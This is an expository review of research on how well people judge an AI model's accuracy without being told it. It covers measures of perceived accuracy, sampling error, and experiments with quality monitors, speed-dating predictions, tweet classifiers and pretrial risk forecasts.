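# Whether people can tell how accurate an AI model is without being told

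## What it means to perceive accuracy, and how it is measured

Perceived accuracy is a person's estimate of how often an AI model is right. People use models to find faces in photographs, score skin lesions and answer questions, but most have no reliable figure for a model's accuracy, so they form an impression from the outputs they see. Experiments that test how good these impressions are range from simulated factory aids in 2016 to conversational assistants in 2026. In a typical experiment, people work with a model for a while, often a pretend one whose outputs the researchers wrote by hand. The researchers then compare what people believe about the model, or how they treat its answers, with its actual record.

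In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether speed-daters wanted to see their dates again. In each of 20 cases, participants read about the speed-dater and the date, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Nobody told them which answers were right. At the end, they had to guess how accurate the model had been. It had been right in 14 cases, or 70%.

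"Accuracy" could mean three different numbers in a case like this. Stated accuracy is the share of correct outputs that users are told a model achieves; Lu and Yin gave users no such figure here. Observed accuracy is the share of correct outputs among those the user sees. It was 70% here, even if the user could not tell the 14 correct predictions from the 6 wrong ones. Perceived accuracy is the user's guess at the share of correct outputs.

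A model's stated accuracy can differ from its observed accuracy even when the stated figure is true. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, told some participants that their model had been 60% accurate on earlier data, and told others 70%, 90% or 95%. All participants then saw the same predictions, which were right in 80% of the first 20 cases. All four stated figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that had those accuracies on a separate set of 500 speed-daters but made identical predictions on the cases in the experiment.

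The observed figure estimates a fourth quantity, the model's real accuracy, which is the share of all cases of the same kind that the model would get right. A user sees only a sample of those cases.

How hard it is to perceive accuracy depends on what the user can find out about each output. It is easiest with outcome feedback, where the user sees the right answer after each case and only has to pay attention and remember. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students the right answer after each conversation with an AI assistant in one experiment and withheld it in the next, with the same task and materials. Yin and colleagues showed users a screen after 20 cases with the model's accuracy so far. Because these users were told the figure, their later behavior shows how they used it but not whether they could have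 worked it out themselves.

Without feedback, users can still judge a model's outputs well if they can see for themselves whether the outputs are correct. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) used a simulated model that drew boxes around human faces in photographs, so participants could check its outputs by eye. Of 157 participants, 153 recognised at least 75% of the correct outputs and at least 75% of the errors, as the researchers required.

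Accuracy is hard to judge when people get no feedback and have no way to check the output. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 lay people 15 AI assessments of whether a skin lesion was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A person without training has little to go on except how convincing the output looks. Speed dating falls between faces and lesions, because people have opinions about it but are sometimes confidently wrong. Lu and Yin knew from a pilot study that most people would confidently get 6 of their 20 cases wrong, so participants who judged the model against their own answers were using an unreliable standard.

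### Accuracy, precision and recall

In everyday speech "precise" and "accurate" mean much the same. In machine learning precision has a narrower meaning, which applies when a model looks for something and can go wrong in two directions. Suppose a model examines 100 photographs of skin lesions, 20 of which show melanoma:

| | Model's answer: melanoma | Model's answer: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (20) | 12 true positives | 8 false negatives |
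| Harmless (80) | 4 false positives | 76 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, (12 true positives + 76 true negatives) / 100 = 88%. Precision is true positives divided by all positive predictions, 12 / (12 + 4 false positives) = 75%, so one positive prediction in four is wrong. Recall is true positives divided by all the cases the model should have found, 12 / (12 + 8 missed cases) = 60%. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) gives the same definitions.

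Accuracy, precision and recall can differ widely. If 80% of the photographs were harmless, a model that answered "harmless" to every one would have an accuracy of 80% and a recall of zero. Its precision would be undefined, since it would make no positive predictions. Someone who thinks a model misses too much may therefore have a fair sense of its recall but a poor sense of its accuracy. Most experiments use accuracy alone, but Ventura and colleagues allowed for these differences by comparing people's judgments with the model's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score (an average of precision and recall) on the cases each person had seen.

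### Estimates, ratings and behaviour

The most direct measure is to ask for a number. Lu and Yin asked for a guess at the model's accuracy; Papenmeier and colleagues asked in how many of 30 cases a text classifier had shown the correct label. The answer comes in the same unit as observed accuracy, so one can subtract:

estimation error = perceived accuracy − observed accuracy

A positive error means the user overestimates the model's accuracy. Researchers want people's impression of accuracy rather than a calculation, so they may try to stop people from counting the model's correct answers. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, told participants not to count, and chose rounds of 30 images partly so that people could not remember the exact share the model got right.

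A user can estimate a model's accuracy correctly while misjudging which outputs are wrong. For example, a user might see 20 outputs, 6 of them wrong, and mark 6 as wrong but be right about only 2 of those. Their accuracy estimate would be 70%, with an estimation error of zero, even though they missed two thirds of the mistakes. Only the error detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that a user recognises as wrong, would reveal this. An estimate may also differ from the share of outputs the user accepted. In one of the groups that Papenmeier and colleagues studied, participants accepted 79% of the labels but then estimated the classifier's accuracy at 73%. Estimates can also change when the model's accuracy does not. In the first of the 2026 experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, the 107 participants gave lower estimates after the third round of images than after the first, although the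 model's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

Trust ratings are easier to collect. Yin and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10, Lu and Yin used one from 1 to 7, and Honeycutt and colleagues averaged people's agreement with three statements, including one that the system performs reliably. A 5 out of 7 can't be converted into percent correct, so ratings can show whether people trust one model more than another, but not whether they overestimate either. Ratings can also fail to detect differences in how people perceive two models. Two of the classifiers that Papenmeier and colleagues tested had the same accuracy but made different mistakes. People's counts implied accuracies of 66% and 73%, a clear difference, but their ratings on a seven-point scale (5.3 and 5.5) did not differ reliably.

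Trust also involves more than accuracy. In *Trust in automation*, a review that supplies much of this field's vocabulary, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Someone could trust a mediocre model in this sense, or not trust an excellent one. In practice, though, lay users may not separate trust from accuracy. Ventura and colleagues asked participants to judge trust, trustworthiness and accuracy separately on every case, and found that they had trouble distinguishing the three.

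In a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, a model's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Final trust ratings showed no effect of these differences, but answers to a direct question about whether the system had changed differed between all three groups. Every participant had seen exactly 18 errors in 90 images by the end, so a person who rated the whole session fairly would have given the same trust rating in any group. The flat ratings are therefore not evidence that people noticed the change and trusted the model regardless.

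The third kind of measure ignores what people report and looks at reliance, how far they follow the model. Yin and colleagues defined two versions, for tasks in which the user answers first, then sees the model's answer, then may revise:

agreement fraction = cases in which the final answer matches the model's / all cases

switch fraction = cases in which the user first disagreed and then adopted the model's answer / cases in which the user first disagreed

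The agreement fraction and the switch fraction can differ widely. Suppose one user initially disagrees with the model in 8 of 20 cases and switches to its answer in 4 of them, while another disagrees in 4 of 20 and never switches. If neither abandons an answer that the model shared, both end up matching the model in 16 cases, an agreement fraction of 80%, but their switch fractions are 50% and zero. The second user did not rely on the model at all, since their matching answers were the same from the start. The agreement rate measures this initial overlap by comparing the model's answers with the user's first ones. The switch fraction excludes these cases, but it is based on few cases when the user and the model mostly agree at first.

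A deeper problem with using reliance as evidence of perception is that following a model can be sensible even when one thinks poorly of it. A person who expects a model to be right 60% of the time should still defer to it on questions where their own guesses are no better than a coin toss. People seem to reason roughly this way. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that participants tended to trust a model more after learning that it had beaten their own score, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that researchers measure well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting how often users follow the AI, even though the two are separate ideas.

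The measures can disagree, so an experiment that uses only one may lead to a different conclusion from an experiment that uses only another. In Jones and colleagues' experiment without feedback, an assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of four conversations, and then tried to talk the participant out of his or her answer to a fifth question. It succeeded 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, respectively, so its record made almost no difference to whether it persuaded people. Yet when participants rated from 1 to 7 how often the assistant had said incorrect things, they gave the always-right version 3.0 and the other two 4.0 each. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the problem too weakly to act on it, or that they were judging the assistant by how often they had gone along with it. The choice of the fifth question may also have mattered, because participants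 had felt especially unsure about it and so had little reason to resist the advice.

### Average error and sensitivity

Even a study that uses nothing but percentage estimates can mislead if it reports only their average error. Consider two imaginary groups, each of which judges the same three models:

| Observed accuracy | Group A's estimate | Group B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75% | 45% |
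| 75% | 75% | 55% |
| 85% | 75% | 65% |
| **Average estimation error** | **0 points** | **−20 points** |
| **Sensitivity** | **0** | **1** |

Sensitivity is the amount by which perceived accuracy rises when real accuracy rises by one point. Group A's average estimate is exactly right, but its sensitivity is zero because its members give every model the same mark, and would give that mark even to a model that was right 30% of the time. Group B marks the models far too low, but it ranks them correctly and perceives the full differences in accuracy between them. Only Group B's judgments help someone choose a model or notice that one has got worse. An average error near zero may mean only that the researchers happened to pick models whose accuracy was close to what people assume anyway.

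Lee and See drew the same distinction for trust. As *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) summarises it, calibration is how closely trust matches what a system can do, and resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. Later authors use "calibration" for both. Ventura and colleagues use it as Lee and See did, for the distance between people's judgments and the model's performance. Jones and colleagues say people calibrate when they rely more on an accurate assistant than on an inaccurate one, which is resolution in Lee and See's terms. Two papers can therefore report opposite findings on whether users are calibrated, and both can be correct. The term "calibration gap" applies the word to confidence. It is the difference between how well a model's own confidence tracks its correctness and how well users' confidence in the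 model tracks it.

Measuring sensitivity requires at least two levels of accuracy, and many well-known studies have only one. The three models in Lu and Yin's first experiment were all 70% accurate, and the three imperfect classifiers of Papenmeier and colleagues were all 73% accurate. People estimated the accuracy of those three classifiers at 66%, 73% and 78%. These estimates average to within about a point of the truth, but the differences between them cannot be due to accuracy, which was the same for all three. Such studies can show that something other than accuracy affects people's estimates, but not whether people would have given a more accurate model a higher estimate.

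### How much 20 outputs can show

Some of the difficulty lies in the evidence rather than in the user. Trying out a model on 20 cases amounts to running a very small test of it, and the statistics of such tests are well understood. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets them out for researchers who compare language models. If a model's accuracy is p and one sees n independent outputs, the standard error, which is the typical distance between observed and real accuracy, is

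√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model is right 70% of the time and a user sees 20 outputs, the standard error of the observed accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.102, or about 10 percentage points. Even a user who marks all 20 outputs correctly will observe an accuracy of 55% or less, or 85% or more, in more than one in five such samples. Expertise cannot reduce this error when the user has only the right-or-wrong record, because the error comes from which outputs the user happened to see.

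It follows that a person's total mistake about a model has two parts:

perceived − real accuracy = (perceived − observed accuracy) + (observed − real accuracy)

A user's estimate can differ from a model's long-run accuracy because the user misjudged the outputs they saw, which is estimation error, or because those outputs were better or worse than usual by chance. This is a good reason to measure estimates against the outputs the user saw. A participant who says 70% after seeing 14 correct outputs out of 20 has perceived them correctly, even if the model would be right only 60% of the time in the long run.

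Comparing two models is harder still, because both records are subject to luck. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and another 80%, and a user wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference while running only a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. Miller's formula, applied to separate sets of outputs, gives the number needed from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

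The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 20 outputs from each model instead of 290, the chance of detection by the same standard drops to about 11%. The worse model would have the better record in nearly 18% of such trials, and the two would tie in another 11%. The required number of outputs rises steeply as the gap in accuracy shrinks. Telling 70% from 90% takes about 59 outputs from each model, while telling 70% from 75% takes about 1,250.

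A user needs fewer questions if they put the same ones to both models. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so sharing them reduces the effect of luck on the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this practice for model comparisons generally. If the two models' results correlate at 0.5, the number of questions needed falls from 290 to about 147. In the most favourable case, where the better model correctly answers every question the worse one does, plus others, it falls to about 71. Few people would put even dozens of the same questions to two assistants.

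In ordinary use, a person may also need to see more outputs because the formula assumes that they are independent, and answers to 20 questions about one tax return or one piece of code are not. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives. A user whose outputs were as closely related would need about nine times as many to estimate the model's general accuracy as precisely as with independent outputs.

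The limit applies to one person drawing conclusions about a model's real accuracy. Experimenters largely escape it, since they can fix a model's record at exactly 70% or 80% and average the estimates of hundreds of participants. That average may reveal a sensitivity too slight to be of practical use to any one participant. The limit explains why a person might not be able to tell a 70% model from an 80% one after an afternoon's use. But participants in the study by Jones and colleagues faced a much larger gap, between an assistant that was right four times out of four and one that was wrong four times out of four. Anyone who could have marked those answers would have had ample evidence to tell the two assistants apart.

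## Early findings that users perceive accuracy correctly

Research on older kinds of automation, such as alarms and detection aids, often found that people underestimated an aid's accuracy even when they saw the right answer after every case. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), 120 people steered a simulated farm vehicle for an hour while a system warned them of obstacles. The simulator showed them immediately whether they had handled each event correctly. The system was right in 229 of 240 events (95.4%), but most participants guessed a lower figure. Sanchez cites four earlier studies with the same result. Older participants also gave lower estimates when the errors came in the second half of the session rather than the first, so recent errors seem to have affected their estimates more.

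*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) mentions a common explanation for why people underestimate an aid's accuracy, which is that they expect machines to be perfect, so errors stand out. But part of the underestimation may be arithmetic. If an aid is right 95.4% of the time, a guess can be at most 4.6 points too high but can easily be 20 points too low, so vague guesses will average below the truth. The same applies to *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (2022), in which people judged simulated X-ray scans with an aid that was right 90% or 100% of the time, and estimated its reliability at 77% on average. Neither result shows whether people would notice that one aid was better than another.

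### The glass factory

Yu, Taib and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy*, tested this with four simulated quality monitors of different accuracy. They asked 22 students and IT professionals to check drinking glasses on an imaginary production line. Participants could not see the glass, but the monitor lit a red lamp if it classed the glass as faulty. They then clicked "Pass" or "Examine", and the screen showed the actual glass, so they learned the right answer on every trial. They won an imaginary $100 for each correct decision and lost $100 for each wrong one. Finally, they rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7.

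Each participant spent 30 trials with each of the four monitors and knew when the monitor changed. The perfect monitor always came first, and the other three followed in random order. The researchers excluded one participant whose ratings were almost all 1s and 7s. They rescaled everyone else's ratings so that each person's lowest became 0 and highest became 1.

| Monitor's accuracy | How average trust developed | Mean rank of trust (4 = highest) |
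|---|---|---|
| 100% | Reached 1 after 13 trials | 3.8 |
| 90% | Settled at a high level from trial 19 | 2.9 |
| 80% | Rose slightly from trial 15 | 2.0 |
| 70% | Fell from before trial 10, to as low as 0.33 | 1.3 |

By the end, average trust was higher for more accurate monitors. But over the last five trials, trust in the 90% monitor did not differ significantly from trust in either the 100% or the 80% monitor.

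Yu and colleagues concluded that users "correctly perceive the accuracy of the system". But they never asked participants how accurate the monitors were, so the conclusion rests on trust ratings. *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017), a second paper on the same experiment, reported a correlation of 0.9996 between the monitors' accuracy and average trust over the last five trials. The four averages therefore lay almost exactly on a straight line, but people could still have had the wrong numbers in mind. If they had thought that the four monitors were right 100%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, the correlation would have been 1, even though they would have underestimated the worst monitor's accuracy by 30 points.

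Some participants may have made roughly that mistake. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Do I Trust a Machine?*, used an algorithm to sort the 21 participants into two groups by their final trust ratings. In the larger group, of 13 people, trust followed the order of accuracy but fell to 0.08 for the 70% monitor, near the bottom of the scale. These participants also overrode that monitor more often, although following it would have earned them more. The researchers suggest that they may have thought it was worse than chance, but say the experiment can't confirm this. In the other group, of 8 people, final trust in the three imperfect monitors lay between 0.70 and 0.94 and did not follow the order of accuracy. With so few people, this could be partly luck. Still, the near-perfect correlation describes the average of all 21 participants, more than a third of whom were in this second group.

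How often participants followed the monitors reveals little about whether they perceived the monitors' accuracy. They followed all four monitors more than 90% of the time, which Yu and colleagues found somewhat surprising. This makes sense because participants had no other information about the glass, so the best policy was to always follow any monitor that was right more than half the time. For example, someone who always follows a 70% accurate monitor will get 70% of the glasses right, while someone who follows it in a random 70% of cases will get only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% right. A person who perceived all four accuracies perfectly would therefore have treated the monitors exactly alike.

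### Why failures move trust more than successes

The 2017 paper also examined how trust changed from one trial to the next. One failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32, and three in a row by 0.58. Successes raised it by less, and the gain levelled off at about 0.2 after four in a row. Yu and colleagues concluded that trust is easier to destroy than to build. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also found that failures lowered trust more than successes raised it, among 75 people who did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid.

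Someone who simply kept count would also react more strongly to failures than to successes, so this pattern need not be a bias against machines. If a monitor has been right in 8 of its first 10 trials, another success raises its accuracy from 80% to 81.8% (9/11), while a failure lowers it to 72.7% (8/11). The failure changes the figure four times as much because failures are rarer and so carry more information. Counting would also explain why failures mattered less as the trials went on, since each new trial is a smaller part of a longer record. Yu and colleagues call this slowdown the "inertia" of trust.

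Counting does not explain all the results. If participants were only keeping count, each further failure in a row would reduce their trust slightly less than the one before, but the third failure reduced it more than the first. Participants may have begun to suspect that the monitor was broken. Another possible explanation is that runs of three failures were most common with the 70% monitor, which people trusted least anyway. The effect of successes also did not shrink steadily, as counting would predict. It was largest between about trial 10 and trial 18, and participants' trust settled only after that.

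### Asking for a number

*Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2019) reported a new experiment in which people did estimate accuracy. Thirty participants judged glasses with the help of seven monitors, whose accuracy ranged from 90% down to 30% in steps of 10 percentage points. They again had 30 trials with each monitor and saw the actual glass every time. After each trial, they used sliders from 0% to 100% to estimate how often the monitor had been right so far and how often they had been right themselves.

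This is much better evidence for the 2016 claim. Average estimates differed between monitors by the fifth trial and stopped changing by about the 25th. The final estimates were close to the truth for the 90%, 80% and 70% monitors. They were off by more than 10 points for the 50%, 40% and 30% monitors, but still in the right order. Sensitivity was well above zero across a range of 60 points, and estimation error was small for the monitors most like products people would use.

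The experiment also made accuracy about as easy to judge as it could be. The researchers spread the errors evenly, so the 80% monitor made exactly two mistakes in every ten trials and its record was never misleading for long. They asked for an estimate after every trial, which must have encouraged people to keep a tally. Participants had no other task, whereas those in Sanchez's study had to steer a vehicle. Participants who always followed the lamp could even work out the monitor's accuracy from their winnings, since a gain of $1,200 over 30 trials means 21 right and 9 wrong, or 70%.

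However, participants significantly overestimated how often they themselves had been right with the three best monitors, even though they could have worked this out from their running total of winnings. They estimated the monitors' accuracy better. Self-flattery may explain the difference, since people have less reason to misremember a monitor's mistakes than their own.

Even people who knew that a monitor was bad did not use that knowledge well. A monitor that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, if one does the opposite of what it indicates. But in the last five trials, people who estimated a monitor's accuracy at 21–30% still followed it 54% of the time, about what one would expect if they thought it was right half the time.

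All of these monitors had a fixed accuracy, and participants knew when one replaced another. Feedback may help less when an aid changes without warning. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants received immediate feedback on their own performance with an automated aid whose reliability changed between blocks of trials. Their trust did not follow the changes, and it declined in both groups.

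### The 70% threshold

The claim that users need about 70% accuracy before they will trust a system also comes from the glass experiments. By the end of the 2016 experiment, participants followed only the 70% monitor significantly less often than the perfect one, so Yu and colleagues put the threshold of acceptable accuracy between 70% and 80%. In the 2019 experiment, trust rose over time for monitors above 70% and fell for those below, and Yu and colleagues advised designers to treat 70% as a threshold.

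The first result is weak evidence for a threshold. The study tested only four levels of accuracy, and with 21 participants, a modest drop in reliance on the 80% monitor could easily have gone undetected. Participants also did not really reject the 70% monitor, since reliance on it stayed above 90%.

The second result has a simpler explanation. People start with some assumption about how accurate a new monitor will be. If they assume it will be right about 70% of the time, their trust will rise if it does better and fall if it does worse. The accuracy at which trust stays the same then shows what people expected, which may have little to do with what they would accept. People could expect different accuracy from a calculator, a weather forecast or a chatbot, and the threshold would differ accordingly.

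Results for the 70% monitor also differed between the two experiments. In 2016, it was the least accurate of four monitors, and trust in it fell steeply after everyone had begun with 30 trials of a perfect monitor. In 2019, it was the third most accurate of seven, and trust rose for the monitors above it and fell for those below it. Participants seem to have judged each monitor partly against the others they had used. Rescaling the ratings exaggerates this effect because it sets each person's lowest rating to zero, however good or bad the worst monitor was.

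*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a similar figure from the literature on automation. Work by Wickens and Dixon found that people may perform worse with an aid than without one when its accuracy is below about 70–75%. This threshold concerns people's performance, and it would hold even if they had no idea how accurate their aid was.

### Telling users the score

Participants in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments received less feedback. They never learned whether any single prediction was right, but halfway through the 40 cases, a screen showed them how many predictions they and the model had gotten right so far. In the first experiment, which had 1,994 participants, the model had been right 80% of the time by that point.

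Before the screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than people who had read 60% or 70%, or no figure. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switch fraction before the screen and 1.4% after it. Participants who could earn 10 cents for each correct answer behaved no differently from those on a flat fee.

The stated accuracy influenced participants before the screen, which suggests that they could not judge the model's accuracy well by themselves. Everyone saw the same predictions, so if participants had been able to tell that about 80% were right, the stated figure should soon have lost most of its influence. Their own answers gave them a poor basis for judging the model, because only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as it did on the first 20 cases.

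Yin and colleagues ran a second experiment with 757 people to test whether the stated accuracy would still matter after a more extreme record. They told participants that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, then showed them a report that it had been right in either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. After a record of 55%, the stated accuracy no longer made a significant difference to how much people followed the model, but after a perfect record, people who had read "60%" still followed it less than people who had read "90%".

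That remaining difference is hard to justify. A model that is right 60% of the time on similar cases has a 0.6²⁰ chance, or about 1 in 27,000, of getting 20 out of 20. Anyone who had read "60%" and then learned of a perfect record therefore had strong reason to disregard the 60%. Someone who had read "90%" and then saw 55% had similarly strong reason to disregard the 90%, since a 90% model would do that badly only about once in 17,000 times.

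The third experiment, with 1,042 people, tested the effect of observed accuracy. The researchers first told people that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, and the model was then right in 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases. Everyone saw identical predictions for the last 20 cases, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what they had seen and read before. People switched to the model's answers more often when its reported accuracy on the first 20 cases was higher, whichever figure they had read at the start. The stated figure also affected behaviour at all three levels of observed accuracy. Yin and colleagues suspect that it had an effect here because 50% and 90% are further apart than the 60% and 90% used in the second experiment.

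People therefore respond to a model's record when they learn it, but they hold on to an earlier claim longer than they should. The comparison in the third experiment covers only the cases after the screen appeared, so it doesn't show whether people had noticed anything about the model's accuracy before then.

### Texts that users can read for themselves

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to decide whether tweets were offensive, a task in which they could check each of a classifier's outputs themselves. The study used only tweets on which at least three earlier annotators had all agreed, so the right answer was seldom in much doubt. Each participant first labelled 15 tweets alone and then saw the same tweets again with the classifier's labels. Of 327 participants, 286 gave valid data.

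The three classifiers were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The researchers made the worst one by training a copy of the best one on reversed labels, so that it called nearly every offensive tweet harmless and vice versa. Some participants saw only the classifier's labels. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet as an explanation, either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words picked at random.

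Without highlighting, average trust on a 19-item questionnaire was 3.0 for the 97% classifier, 2.6 for the 76% one and 2.0 for the 3% one. No version of a less accurate classifier scored higher than any version of a more accurate one. People clearly noticed large differences in accuracy, but their trust did not change in proportion. Trust fell by 0.4 when accuracy dropped 21 points, from 97% to 76%, and by only 0.6 when accuracy dropped a further 73 points. The questionnaire may have understated the differences in trust because it also covers attitudes unrelated to the classifier, such as a person's general readiness to trust.

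Highlighting random words also lowered trust in the 76% classifier, from 2.6 to 2.2, even though its labels were just as accurate as before. That drop was as large as the one between the 97% and 76% classifiers. Participants also rated the 3% classifier as less predictable than the 97% one (2.1 against 3.2 without highlighting), although the two always gave opposite labels and so were equally easy to predict. Participants' low opinion of the 3% classifier's accuracy seems to have affected their other judgments of it.

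Participants' responses to wrong labels are more telling. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people gave up their own correct label for the classifier's wrong one. Without highlighting, people did this in 6% of possible cases with the 97% accurate classifier, 11% with the 76% one and 9% with the 3% one. They kept their own label about nine times in ten, however accurate the classifier was. They had chosen their labels minutes earlier, which must have made them less likely to switch. The one large exception was the 97% classifier with its most influential words highlighted, where people switched in 36% of cases. That figure rests on very little data, because this classifier made at most about one mistake per person.

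Papenmeier and colleagues cite the 2017 glass paper by Yu and colleagues for the finding that users can detect a classifier's accuracy without being told it. The citation is correct but omits that participants saw the actual glass after every decision. All of these experiments gave people some information about the correct answers. In the tweet experiment, participants could judge the labels for themselves by reading the tweets. Yin and colleagues told participants only the total, after 20 cases, and two years later Lu and Yin withheld the total as well.

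## Judging a model without being shown the right answers

Sometimes nobody learns the right answers in time to help users. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and a court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether people could judge the accuracy of an algorithm that courts might use to decide whether to jail a defendant before trial.

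### Forecasts about defendants and borrowers

Participants read profiles of 25 real defendants whom US courts had released before trial. They estimated the chance, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, that each defendant had missed a court date or been arrested again. Of the 554 participants, 304 also saw forecasts from an algorithm that Green and Chen had trained on court records. Participants got no feedback on what the defendants had gone on to do. At the end, the 304 who had seen the forecasts rated the algorithm's accuracy from 1 to 5.

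A forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong, so Green and Chen scored each forecast by how close it came to the outcome:

score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise. A 30% forecast therefore scores 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1. Each participant saw a different random sample of defendants, so the algorithm's average score varied across participants, from 0.69 to 0.91. Participants' ratings had no significant relationship with these scores.

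Careless answers probably don't explain this, because the same participants could generally tell how strongly the algorithm had influenced them. But they were poor judges of their own forecasts, and the more confident they said they were, the worse they tended to do.

Their own forecasts were also a weak standard for judging the algorithm. People who worked without it averaged a score of 0.756. Someone who answered 30% for every defendant, about the share who broke the terms of their release, would have scored about 0.79. The algorithm scored 0.807.

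Later that year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, repeated the test with 1,156 people who made forecasts about defendants and 732 who forecast whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each person made 40 forecasts in one of six conditions. One condition had no algorithm. In the other five, Green and Chen checked whether people rated the algorithm's accuracy higher when its forecasts had been better:

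| Condition | What participants saw | Relationship, defendants | Relationship, loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The algorithm's forecast | None | None |
| Default | The forecast, already filled in as their answer | None | Negative |
| Update | The forecast, after making their own; they then answered again | Negative | Negative |
| Explanation | The forecast and the facts that had raised or lowered it | None | None |
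| Feedback | The forecast and, after answering, the real outcome | None | None |

The average rating was 3.1 for defendants and 3.3 for loans. Better forecasts were not associated with significantly higher ratings in any condition, and in three cases they were associated with lower ones.

The negative results may have arisen because the analysis controlled for each participant's own score. If two people have the same score but one had a higher-scoring algorithm, that person must have departed from its forecasts more often or more unwisely. People who think poorly of an algorithm are likely to depart from it more, so low ratings could accompany high algorithm scores even if participants had no sense of those scores.

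The lack of a positive relationship is also weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone who forecast the same kind of outcome used the same algorithm, and its score varied only with the cases each person saw. If an algorithm gives every defendant a 30% forecast and the true risk is 30%, the standard deviation of its score is 0.18 for one case and about 0.04 for an average over 25 cases. Among 304 participants, luck alone would then produce averages from roughly 0.7 to 0.9, which is about the range in the first study. A participant whose algorithm scored 0.91 had an easy set of defendants, and had little chance of knowing this without seeing the outcomes.

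These experiments therefore can't show whether people would notice that one algorithm was better than another. They do show that people's ratings were unrelated to how accurate the forecasts had been in the cases they saw. This matters because, as Green and Chen note, many proponents of such algorithms argue that judges have the final say and can tell when to rely on a forecast.

The Feedback condition is a fairer test, since its 323 participants saw the outcome after every forecast. Their ratings were still unrelated to the algorithm's score. But luck would typically move an average over 40 cases by only about 0.03, which is hard to notice even when the outcomes are shown.

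Seeing outcomes also seems to have misled people about what a good forecast looks like. Among participants judging defendants, 43% of first forecasts matched the algorithm's, but only 26% of later ones did, because participants moved towards answers of 0% and 100%. They apparently began to treat the task as a yes-or-no question after seeing a yes-or-no outcome. Their forecasts were no better than those of people who had no algorithm.

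### Agreement as a substitute for the right answer

When people can't compare a model's answers with the right ones, they can compare them with their own. Psychologists have studied this habit in people taking advice from other people. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) described "egocentric discounting", the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than an adviser's. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people trust and follow an adviser more when the adviser agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. Lu and Yin, who drew on this research for their speed-dating experiments, note that agreement can be a reliable sign of an adviser's quality if the two people judge independently, but can mislead if they share biases.

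The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a user is right with probability p and a model with probability q, and that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Solving for the model's accuracy gives

q = (A + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

A user who knew their own accuracy could therefore work out the model's without seeing the right answers. For example, someone who is right 90% of the time and agrees with a model on 74% of questions can infer that the model is right (0.74 + 0.9 − 1) / (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 80% of the time.

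The method works much less well for users who are less accurate themselves. When the model's accuracy changes by one point, the agreement rate changes by only 2p − 1 points. To get back from agreement to accuracy, the user has to divide by 2p − 1, and this also magnifies any error due to luck. With n questions, the standard error of the inferred accuracy is

√(A(1 − A) / n) / (2p − 1)

For a model that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

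| User's own accuracy | Agreement rate | Standard error after 20 questions | Questions needed to match 20 with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 9 points | 20 |
| 90% | 74% | 12 points | 38 |
| 60% | 56% | 55 points | 770 |
| 50% | 50% | No estimate possible | No number is enough |

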